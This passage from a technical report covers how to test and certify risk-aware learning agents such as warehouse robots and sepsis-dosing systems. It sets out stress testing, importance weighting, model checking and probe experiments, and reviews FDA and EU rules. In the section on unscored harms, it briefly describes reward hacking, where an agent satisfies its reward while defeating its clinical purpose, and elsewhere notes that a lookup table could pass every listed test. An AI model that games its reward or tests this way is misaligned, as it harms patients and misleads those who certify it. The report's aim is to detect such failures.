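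A safety margin can cover part of this gap. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Pappas, 2022) shows how the risk of one system can bound the risk of a slightly different one if their paths stay close. For example, if a real robot is never more than 10 centimetres from its simulated path, its distance from a fixed obstacle is at most 10 centimetres less than in simulation, so its VaR and CVaR are at most 10 centimetres higher. The tester still has to measure how closely the paths match.

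### Searching for failures

When failures are as rare as one in a million, nearly every random run ends well and reveals nothing about how the robot fails. Adaptive stress testing searches for failures instead. An adversary, which is a second learning program, controls whatever chance would normally decide, such as wheel slips, sensor noise or a pedestrian's next step. It learns by reinforcement learning to make the robot fail, and its reward for a run is

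ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + (a bonus for a failure, or a penalty for how far the robot was from failing),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the disturbances it chose. The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so the adversary looks for likely failures and not just spectacular ones. The temporal-logic score can serve as the penalty, since it shows the adversary how close a near miss was.

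Suppose a legged robot takes three steps across ice, has a 1% chance of slipping on each step, and falls only if it slips on all three. It falls in one crossing in a million. If a tester raises the chance of a slip to 50%, the robot falls in 12.5% of test runs, but its real failure rate is still one in a million.

Importance sampling converts the failure rate in the test to the real failure rate. The tester weights each run by its real probability divided by its probability in the test. For a run with three slips, the weight is (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 in a million. Multiplying this by the test's 12.5% failure rate gives one in a million, the correct rate. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 8% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need 3 million runs without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a million.

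The adversary's runs are hard to reweight because the adversary changes its behaviour as it learns and tends to repeat the failures it has found. The tester can use those failures to choose a fixed set of test probabilities, then estimate the failure rate from fresh runs.

The estimate can still miss a different kind of failure. Suppose the robot also falls whenever its balance sensor cuts out, which happens in 1 crossing in 10,000. If the tester makes slips more common but leaves the sensor's failure rate unchanged, 1,000 runs have a 90% chance of including no sensor failure. The tester would then report a failure rate about 100 times too low, with a misleadingly small standard error. An adversary that also controlled the sensor could find this failure and would select it over three slips because its log-probability is higher (−9.2 compared with −13.8).

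The weights also depend on the assumed probabilities. If the real chance of a slip is 2% instead of the assumed 1%, the robot falls eight times as often. When the adversary's search finds no failures, the tester can't apply the rule for clean runs, because the search may have been poor.

### Judging a treatment policy from records

A tester can't give patients random doses to see how often an agent harms them. The usual alternative is to estimate the agent's results from the records of patients whom doctors treated, again with importance weights. Each patient's weight is the product, over all decisions, of

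(probability that the agent would choose the recorded treatment) / (probability that the doctors would choose it).

Patients whose treatment resembles the agent's choices get more weight. Adding up the weights of the patients with each outcome gives an estimate of the whole distribution of outcomes that the agent's choices would produce, and so of both CVaR and the average.

Suppose a hospital gave treatment A to 900 of 1,000 similar patients and B to the other 100, two of whom had severe reactions. As before, A causes 2 units of harm to everyone and a severe reaction to B causes 100. If an agent would give each treatment to half the patients, each patient who took A has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each who took B has a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5.

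The weights add up to 1,000, and the two severe reactions account for 10 of that. The worst 5% by weight, 50 in total, therefore consists of 10 at 100 units of harm and 40 at 2 units, which gives a CVaR of 21.6. Under the doctors' policy the CVaR is 5.9, although average harm is 2 units under both policies.

The CVaR estimate depends almost entirely on the two people who had severe reactions. If only one had, the estimate would have been 11.8. If neither had, it would have been 2, and the agent would have looked no riskier than a policy of always giving A. If the true rate of severe reactions is 2%, a sample of this size has a 13% chance of containing none.

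A common warning sign is a small effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each patient's weight. Here it is 360, so the weighted records are roughly as informative about an average as 360 patients treated by the agent. This number can look adequate even when only two patients determine the tail, as they do here. An evaluator who reports CVaR should also report how many patients contribute to it.

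The effective sample size shrinks quickly over a series of decisions because the weights multiply. Suppose doctors choose equally between two doses, and the agent chooses one of them 75% of the time. A single decision reduces the effective sample size by a fifth. After 20 decisions, which is 80 hours of treatment in four-hour steps, 10,000 patients give an effective sample size of about 115. If the agent always chooses one particular dose, only about one patient in a million will have received its choice all 20 times. This is why Sun and Tang's four-hour sepsis policy had an effective sample size of only 26 patients. Weighting also cannot evaluate a dose that doctors never gave.

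The probabilities of the doctors' decisions are also estimates. If an evaluator overestimates each one by 10%, the weight of a patient with 20 decisions is too small by a factor of 6.7. Dividing by the total weight, as many evaluators do, cancels such an error only if it affects all patients equally.

Even perfect weights can't correct for something the doctors saw but the records omit. Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the records, but half are frail, which only the doctors could see. Whichever of two doses they get, 20% of the frail patients die and 5% of the others do. Doctors give the strong dose to 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the others.

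| | Frail patients | Other patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dose | 400 | 100 | 85 | 17% |
| Weak dose | 100 | 400 | 40 | 8% |

In the records, the strong dose appears to double mortality, although it has no effect. An agent that always gives the weak dose would therefore have an estimated mortality of 8%, compared with 12.5% under the doctors, but its true mortality would also be 12.5%. Hidden confounding causes this error, and data from more patients would only make the wrong estimate look more certain. An evaluator can calculate how large a hidden difference between patients would have to be to erase the agent's apparent advantage, then ask clinicians whether a difference that large is plausible.

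### Checking every path through a model

Model checking calculates the exact probability of any outcome the tester specifies, rather than estimating it from samples. It requires a complete model of how patients move between states. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies this method to sepsis and contrasts it with the importance-weighted estimates that Komorowski and colleagues used for the AI Clinician, which vary by chance and come with no formal guarantee.

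Gross illustrates the input with a small model. In the first state, one treatment leads to survival with a probability of 30% and to a second state with a probability of 70%. The other leads to the second state with a probability of 40% and to death with a probability of 60%. From the second state, 80% of patients survive. The first treatment therefore gives a survival rate of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 86%, and the other 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. Every policy in this model has a survival rate between those two figures.

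COOL-MC does the same for ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark built from the records of about 17,000 patients, with 716 patient states and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Gross proved that every policy in this model has a 90-day survival rate between 63.3% and 87.51%.

With a temporal logic, we can ask more detailed questions. Under any policy, at least 44% of the model's patients reach a state with severe organ failure, defined as a SOFA score in the top quarter. The best possible chance of surviving without reaching such a state is 46.7%. These answers are more informative than the CVaR of death, which is at its maximum under every policy in this model for any α up to about 0.125.

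Gross also trained a neural network that achieves the model's maximum survival rate, 87.51%. The network first learned to copy an optimal policy that the model checker had calculated, and during further training a filter replaced any suboptimal dose with an optimal one. The result therefore confirms that the network learned the policy, but it isn't independent evidence that the policy is good.

The more useful finding is that the network's doses seem to depend most on the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. Gross removed each of the network's 47 inputs in turn and recalculated the survival rate, which fell most when this input was removed. A second method ranked it as the most important input in 93.4% of states. Gross suggests that the network may simply continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition.

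Each of the 716 states has one fixed set of input values, so another possible explanation is that the network uses the previous fluid volume as a label for the state. Either behavior could fail with real patients, whose values vary continuously, and the problem would not be detectable from a survival rate of 87.51%.

All these proofs are about the model. It sorts patients into groups, uses records from 2001 to 2012 to estimate how they move between groups, and treats the estimates as exact. There are 17,900 combinations of group and dose, slightly more than the number of patients. Each patient contributes several decisions, but doctors rarely give unusual doses, so many of the probabilities probably come from very few cases. A policy designed to harm real patients could surely do worse than the lower limit of 63.3%. The model is too narrow to show this because the records contain only treatments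 that doctors thought reasonable.

Small errors in the model can also add up. If it understated the risk of death by half a percentage point at each of 20 steps, true survival would be about 79% instead of 87.5%. Choudhary and colleagues, who built the benchmark, warn against using it to guide medical practice, and Gross repeats the warning.

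## What a passed test does not prove

A warehouse robot that never exceeds 1 metre per second could complete 300 test runs without a collision, even if it has no internal representation of bad outcomes. A robot that predicts collisions, weighs them and slows down only where they are likely could get the same result. The test shows that harm was low in the conditions the tester chose, but calling a robot risk-aware requires further evidence about why harm was low.

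No amount of outside testing can strictly prove risk-awareness. For any finite list of situations, a programmer could write a table of the actions a risk-aware agent would take, and a robot following that table would pass every test on the list. A tester can still make such a table an unlikely explanation for a pass by choosing situations where habit and a real assessment of risk lead to different actions.

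### Separating awareness from habit

Options with equal averages and different tails, such as treatments A and B, can help a tester tell risk-awareness from habit. Suppose a robot has to cross an aisle used by forklifts. Crossing fast causes 2 units of damage from wear every time. Crossing slowly causes none in 98% of cases and 100 units in the other 2%, when a forklift hits the robot. Both average 2 units, but the slow crossing has the worse tail, so a robot that is slow out of habit makes the wrong choice. If the tester also makes the risky option slightly less damaging on average, a risk-neutral robot will choose it, so it can't pass by happening to break a tie the right way. Over 20 such pairs, a robot that chose by coin toss would have only a 2% chance of picking the better tail at least 15 times.

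A perfect score could also mean that the designer raised the penalty for a collision to 1,000 units and trained the robot on average costs alone. A tester with access to the software can check this by changing α after training, because an agent that stores whole distributions can immediately re-rank its options, while one that stores only averages can't.

Greenberg and colleagues' maze is close to a paired test, because the short route is better on average and the long route is better for CVaR at α = 0.05. It falls short because the averages differ and because an agent that took the long route out of habit would also pass. Moghimi and Ku's HIV experiments and Zeng and Dixit's trials with a legged robot compare agents by their overall scores rather than by their choices between matched options. None of these studies includes a matched test of a dosing agent or a physical robot, though such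 a test may exist.

Calibration tests whether an agent accurately predicts its own bad outcomes. Suppose a robot states, before each of 1,000 runs, the cost it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If its predictions are sound and costs vary continuously, about 50 runs should exceed their stated costs, and the count should rarely fall outside 36 to 64. A count of 90 would mean the robot underestimates its risk of high costs. The tester can then compare the average cost of the runs that exceeded their stated costs with the CVaR the robot predicted.

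A robot could pass this calibration check by always stating the same figure. If the true chance of exceeding that figure is 1% in half the runs and 9% in the other half, it is still exceeded in about 50 of every 1,000 runs. The tester therefore has to check calibration separately for easy and difficult conditions. Even if the predictions are good in both, the robot may not use them when choosing what to do.

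Akella and Ames's group checked predicted limits against a much larger sample of runs, but the tester made those predictions, not the robot. Wizgall and colleagues compared uncertainty estimates with known truths, but no agent acted on the estimates. Neither study compared an agent's own predicted tail of costs with the costs it then incurred.

Adding and removing hazards tests whether caution follows risk. The table shows how fast three imaginary robots might drive, in metres per second.

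| Situation | Always slow | Slows near any object | Weighs the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty aisle | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Cardboard box beside the aisle | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Person beside the aisle | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Person behind a fixed barrier | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Person beside the aisle, wet floor | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

If the tester used only an empty aisle and an aisle with a person beside it, the second and third robots would look identical. The box changes the severity of a collision, while the barrier and the wet floor change its likelihood. Removing the hazard also matters, because a robot that stays slow for an hour after the person leaves is no longer responding to the risk.

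A tester can test a dosing agent by adding kidney failure to a simulated patient's record and leaving everything else unchanged. The agent should then lower the dose of a drug that the kidneys clear. But the edited record may describe a patient who could not exist, in which case the agent's response is weak evidence of how it would dose real patients.

In Festor and colleagues' windy grid world, the agent's estimate of chance followed the hazard, but that result does not show what the agent did in response.

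A tester can connect the two by inspecting the agent's internals. The tester first trains a small model, called a probe, to predict the severity of a hazard from the activity inside the agent's network. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the agent may not use it. To check whether it does, the tester alters that activity and observes whether the agent becomes more or less cautious. Festor and colleagues, Moghimi and Ku, and Zeng and Dixit do not report such an experiment. In a related experiment, Gross removed a sepsis network's inputs one at a time and found that the network seemed to depend mostly on the previous dose of fluid.

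The right place to test depends on the agent's design. Ahmadi and colleagues' filter calculates CVaR before every step, so a tester can change the predicted disturbances and see how the step changes. In Moghimi and Ku's agent, the critic shapes the actor during training, but the actor can then run without it, so editing the critic's predicted distribution would not change the actor's actions. Such an agent may have learned cautious actions without keeping any record of the outcomes that made them sensible, even though its designers trained it on CVaR.

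### The case for judging behaviour alone

A certifier might reply that risk-awareness doesn't matter in itself, because people suffer from what a robot does, and two robots that cause the same harm deserve the same verdict. Majumdar and Pavone include this view in their axioms as law invariance, under which their imaginary certification agency would require the same deposit for a slow robot and a risk-aware one if their costs had the same distribution. A certifier who insisted on awareness would also have to reject a slow arm behind a locked fence, which may be safer than any learning robot. Inspecting a robot's internals is also less reliable than counting its collisions.

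This is convincing as long as the robot operates under the test conditions. Suppose the slow robot drives at 1 metre per second and brakes when a person is 30 centimetres away. On dry concrete, with a friction coefficient of 0.6, it stops in about 9 centimetres. On a wet floor with a coefficient of 0.1, it needs 51 centimetres and hits the person. Tests on dry concrete might not distinguish this robot from one that detects its wheels slipping and slows on the wet floor to about 0.77 metres per second, the highest speed at which it could still stop in time.

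Awareness helps only if the estimates behind it are right. If the second robot misjudged the coefficient as 0.3, it would consider 1.33 metres per second safe but need 90 centimetres to stop, so it would do worse than the slow robot. A fixed limit of 0.5 metres per second would be safe on either floor.

Behavioural tests are enough when the certifier can list the conditions of use and the owner can enforce them. The certifier can add a wet floor to the tests, or any other hazard that someone thinks of. But a robot approved for any warehouse, or a dosing agent approved for any adult, will meet conditions that nobody listed. The certifier then has to predict its behaviour in those conditions from how it makes decisions, so evidence of its risk-awareness and of how its estimates fail becomes relevant.

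### Unscored harms and unfamiliar conditions

A test that uses the same cost function as training will miss any harm that the function omits. If a surgical robot's cost function leaves out pressure on a nerve, the robot can press on the nerve in every operation and still have a CVaR of zero for that harm at any α. Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, call this kind of error the persistent vulnerability of reinforcement learning in surgery, because an agent can find shortcuts that satisfy the reward but defeat its clinical purpose.

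The best partial answer is to have people who did not write the cost function list the possible harms, and to monitor patients after release for harms nobody listed. Monitoring works only if someone connects the harm to the agent. If an agent damages the kidneys of 5 in every 1,000 patients, and staff suspect the agent in one in ten of those cases, a hospital treating 1,000 patients a month will get one report every two months on average. Harm that appears a year after treatment may not be reported at all.

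Conditions of use can also differ from those of the test even when the cost function is complete. Akella and colleagues note that roboticists often set safety margins from past experiments, which may not represent a real disaster. In surgery, Shahid and colleagues found that only seven of 220 studies tested the same system both in simulation and on a real robot. Success rates on the real robot ranged from 10 percentage points higher than in simulation to 50 points lower, while average position errors differed by at most 0.61 millimetres. These measures came from different tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but a tester who looked only at position errors might think that simulation predicts real performance very well.

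Staged deployment addresses this gap better than more simulation does. An agent can begin by making recommendations that nobody follows, then treat patients under close supervision at one hospital, and then move to others. Each stage limits how many people an unexpected fault can affect. But while nobody follows the recommendations, researchers learn nothing about the effects of the recommended doses. They also learn little about winter infections from a trial that runs from April to September, and hospitals that volunteer for early stages may have more staff than those that join later.

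### People who adapt to the agent

People learn what an agent does and change their own behaviour. Suppose a worker steps in front of a robot in 1 of every 10,000 passes, and the robot's brakes fail in 1 of every 1,000 emergency stops. The robot then hits someone once in 10 million passes. Now suppose workers notice that the robot always seems to stop, and so step in front of it 100 times as often. It will then hit someone once in 100,000 passes, even though the robot and its brakes have not changed since the test.

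The European Union's Machinery Regulation partly addresses this by requiring manufacturers to plan for misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour" and to avoid giving operators monitoring tasks that need lengthy concentration. Manufacturers can guess that workers will become careless, but will find it hard to predict how careless.

Owners can monitor warning signs that are more common than accidents, such as the robot's emergency stops or the share of a dosing agent's recommendations that physicians change. A rise in emergency stops from 1 to 100 per 10,000 passes would be obvious long before anyone was hurt. A drop in the share of changed recommendations is harder to interpret, because the agent may have improved or the physicians may have stopped checking. Retesting with people who have used the agent for months can help show which explanation is right, though people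 tend to pay more attention than usual when they know they are being tested.

### An agent that keeps learning

A test result applies only to the version tested. If an agent updates itself every week and each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault within a year is 41%.

An agent's caution can also remove the evidence that caution is needed. Suppose an agent learns which patients are likely to react badly to treatment B and gives B only to those whose risk of a severe reaction is 0.1%. There is a 61% chance that the next 500 records of B contain no severe reaction. An agent updated on only those records could learn that B is harmless and give it to everyone, which would bring the reaction rate back to 2%. Keeping old records in the training data reduces this danger, as does testing every update on a fixed set of cases, with the option of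 returning to the previous version. However, the fixed set will gradually stop resembling current patients, and designers who see its results often enough may fit the agent to it.

In the United States, a manufacturer can agree with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on a plan for future changes to a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) advises that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles the FDA agreed with the Canadian and British regulators, presents such plans as a way to manage risk through continued monitoring.

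The December 2024 version of the guidance covered changes that software makes automatically as well as changes that people make, according to National Law Review's *FDA Releases Long-Anticipated Guidance*. Healthcare Dive reported that changes should be specific enough to verify, and that manufacturers should state whether devices will change the same way everywhere or adapt to each hospital or patient. If an agent adapts to each hospital, its versions can differ, and a test of one version does not cover the others.

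Such a plan protects against tail risk only if its validation measures tail risk. Suppose an agent gives everyone treatment A, and an update switches them all to a version of B with a reaction rate of 1.8%. Average harm falls from 2 units to 1.8, so the update passes a test based on averages, even though CVaR at α = 0.05 rises from 2 to 36.

The Machinery Regulation restricts learning more directly by forbidding a machine to change its own settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. The risk assessment must also cover hazards the manufacturer can foresee from the machine's intended evolution. Nobody can inspect every change a network might make, so the practical way to comply is probably to let the agent learn within limits it cannot alter. Zeng and Dixit's legged robot, which only chooses among pretrained policies, would be easier to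 check than one that rewrites its policy, although a tester would still have to examine the switches between policies.

According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a company that sells testing services, notes that the regulation doesn't define this phrase. The phrase may cover only systems that learn after release, or it may also cover those that learned during development and then stopped. Most machine learning in use is of the second kind, so under the narrower reading, most safety components that use machine learning would fall outside this requirement.

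### Events too rare to sample

Showing that a failure occurs less than once in a million runs takes about 3 million runs without that failure, which is infeasible for most physical robots and all clinical trials. Another option is a safety case, a structured argument that breaks a claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each.

Suppose the claim is that a dosing system gives a lethal dose less than about once in a million decisions. Tests support the estimates that the agent proposes such a dose once in 1,000 decisions and that a separate dose limiter lets through 1 in 1,000 of those doses. Multiplying the two rates gives one in a million, and a few thousand runs of each part are enough to support the two rates.

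The multiplication assumes that the two failures are independent. If 5% of the lethal proposals come from a wrong body weight in the patient's record, and the limiter reads the same record, it will let all of those through. The true rate is then about 51 in a million, which is 51 times the calculated rate. A good safety case states the assumption of independence so that a reviewer can ask where the limiter gets the weight, since a reviewer who doesn't think to ask will accept the wrong figure.

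The same structure can bring together evidence on the other gaps, such as who listed the harms, which hospitals took part in each stage, and what level of emergency stops would halt the robots. The manufacturer usually writes the argument and has an interest in its conclusion, so even a detailed and persuasive safety case can be unsound.

### What the rules require

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The Machinery Regulation's definition is nearly the same. Both definitions include the quantities a tail measure requires, but neither specifies how to combine them. If a manufacturer multiplies probability by severity, treatments A and B have the same risk of 2. A grid with separate classes for probability and severity would distinguish them, and the manufacturer would then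 decide which classes are acceptable. In either case, the manufacturer assesses the risk, and the agent itself need not represent any risk.

The FDA has no binding rule on this point. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* recommends managing risk throughout a device's life, but it was still a draft in July 2026, and its completion was on the B-list of the FDA's guidance agenda. According to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, the draft advises manufacturers to use a companion document that applies ISO 14971 to machine learning. The FDA's summaries of this draft and of its final guidance on planned changes mention neither a measure of tail risk nor evidence that the agent is aware of risk.

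In Europe, dosing agents and warehouse robots are now regulated differently. The EU AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties and changed which products they cover.

| | Medical devices | Machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Main AI requirements | AI Act, alongside medical device law | Machinery Regulation |
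| Key dates | high-risk duties apply from 2 August 2028 | Regulation applies from 20 January 2027; added AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |

The other new date, 2 December 2027, applies to a separate list of uses, such as remote biometric identification. The law firm Freshfields groups machinery with medical devices under the AI Act's August 2028 deadline. For machinery, this is now the deadline for applying requirements modelled on the Act through the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) stresses that the change reorganises the duties without abolishing them, but adds that their effect will depend on what the European Commission writes. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the industry body DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the change for machinery but complained that medical device makers still face both sets of rules. The Commission may yet relieve these makers of some AI Act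 duties where medical device law gives equivalent protection.

The Omnibus could leave learning agents outside these requirements. A manufacturer that sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A dosing agent first sold in July 2028 could therefore stay on the market for years, and its maker would have a reason to describe later updates as minor.

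The Omnibus also narrows the meaning of "safety component". Under its recitals, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant only for performance or automation do not qualify. A manufacturer might argue that the definition covers a barrier filter but not the learned walking policy that could cause the falls the filter is meant to prevent.

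The Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring evidence from the agent itself. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space and, where relevant, show operators its planned actions and the reasons for them. Its software-based safety systems must also record data on their safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year. An investigator could use these records to check whether the machine became more cautious when a hazard appeared. But the regulation provides for using them only to demonstrate conformity at an authority's request, and a machine that always moves slowly could conform.

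None of these provisions requires a tail measure or proof that an agent is aware of risk. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance to suit the system's purpose. A manufacturer could choose a limit on CVaR, but a minimum success rate would also fit the wording.
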